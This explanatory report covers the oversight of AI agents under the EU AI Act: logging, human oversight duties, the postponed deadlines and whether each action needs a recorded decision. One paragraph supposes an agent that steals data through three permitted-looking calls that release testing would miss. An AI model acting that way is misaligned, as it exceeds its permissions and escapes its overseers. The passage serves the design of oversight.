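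A single harmful action is weak evidence that the rate of harmful actions has risen, since in a sample of 300 it raises the upper bound on that rate only from 1.0% to 1.6%. But to decide whether to hold actions for a few days, the company only has to weigh the disruption against the harm that might otherwise follow, without proving that the rate has risen.

The hold should be as narrow as the evidence allows. If the clerk held all 180 daily small payments, reviewing them would take four and a half hours a day, and she would soon start to rush. She could instead hold payments to the suppliers involved in the three suspicious requests and to any account changed in the past 90 days. The owner should review the hold within two working days, and it should stay in force until then.

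### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its rules on logs and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices is not, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. A company with a recruitment agent will therefore have to follow these rules, and the invoice company could adopt them as good practice.

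It will have more time than the original Act allowed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, the amendment itself took effect on 27 July. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

| Why the system is high-risk | Duties apply from |
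|---|---|
| Its use is on the list in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| It is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date mostly fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A company that relies on the exemption for older systems should check whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change.

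Article 12 is one of the three articles that matter most for supervision. It requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system's operation and the product after its sale. These purposes don't specify which fields to record, so a log could serve them without including the clerk's reason or a copy of her screen.

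The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer must supply the system in a way that lets those people understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

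The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version from before the Omnibus, requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities. They must inform workers before using such a system at work, and inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or supports decisions about them. A rejected applicant, for example, should know that an agent took part in the selection.

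### Whether oversight must be shown for each action

The Act doesn't state how detailed the proof of oversight has to be. *Article 14 at runtime* argues that every consequential action by an agent needs a recorded decision to permit it, deny it or send it to a person, along with the reason. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data could steal that data through three calls that each look acceptable, and testing the model before release wouldn't reveal this.

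In a comment on the post, Remy Wehrung said the first question should be why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. He pointed out that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara replied that banks do score every transaction automatically and send a small share to people. He added that outsiders can't check a company's reasons for granting a permission unless they can see how the agent used it. None of this is official guidance, and the post also promotes an open-source tool for keeping such records.

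The official text doesn't support a general duty to have a person approve each action. Among high-risk systems, legislators explicitly required that degree of control only for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14, a company generally can't act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The post also treats Article 14 as a duty of the companies that use agents, although the article mainly governs how developers build the agents.

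A record of each consequential action is easier to defend than a monthly total. Overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and a total can't show that they could do so in a given case. For a recruitment agent, it would be sensible to record every rejection with the rule applied, the evidence and any human decision, and to let people review only the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

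The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying these articles, which may settle the question. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published none specifically about agents. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for bodies that certify AI systems, but this adds no duties for companies that use agents.
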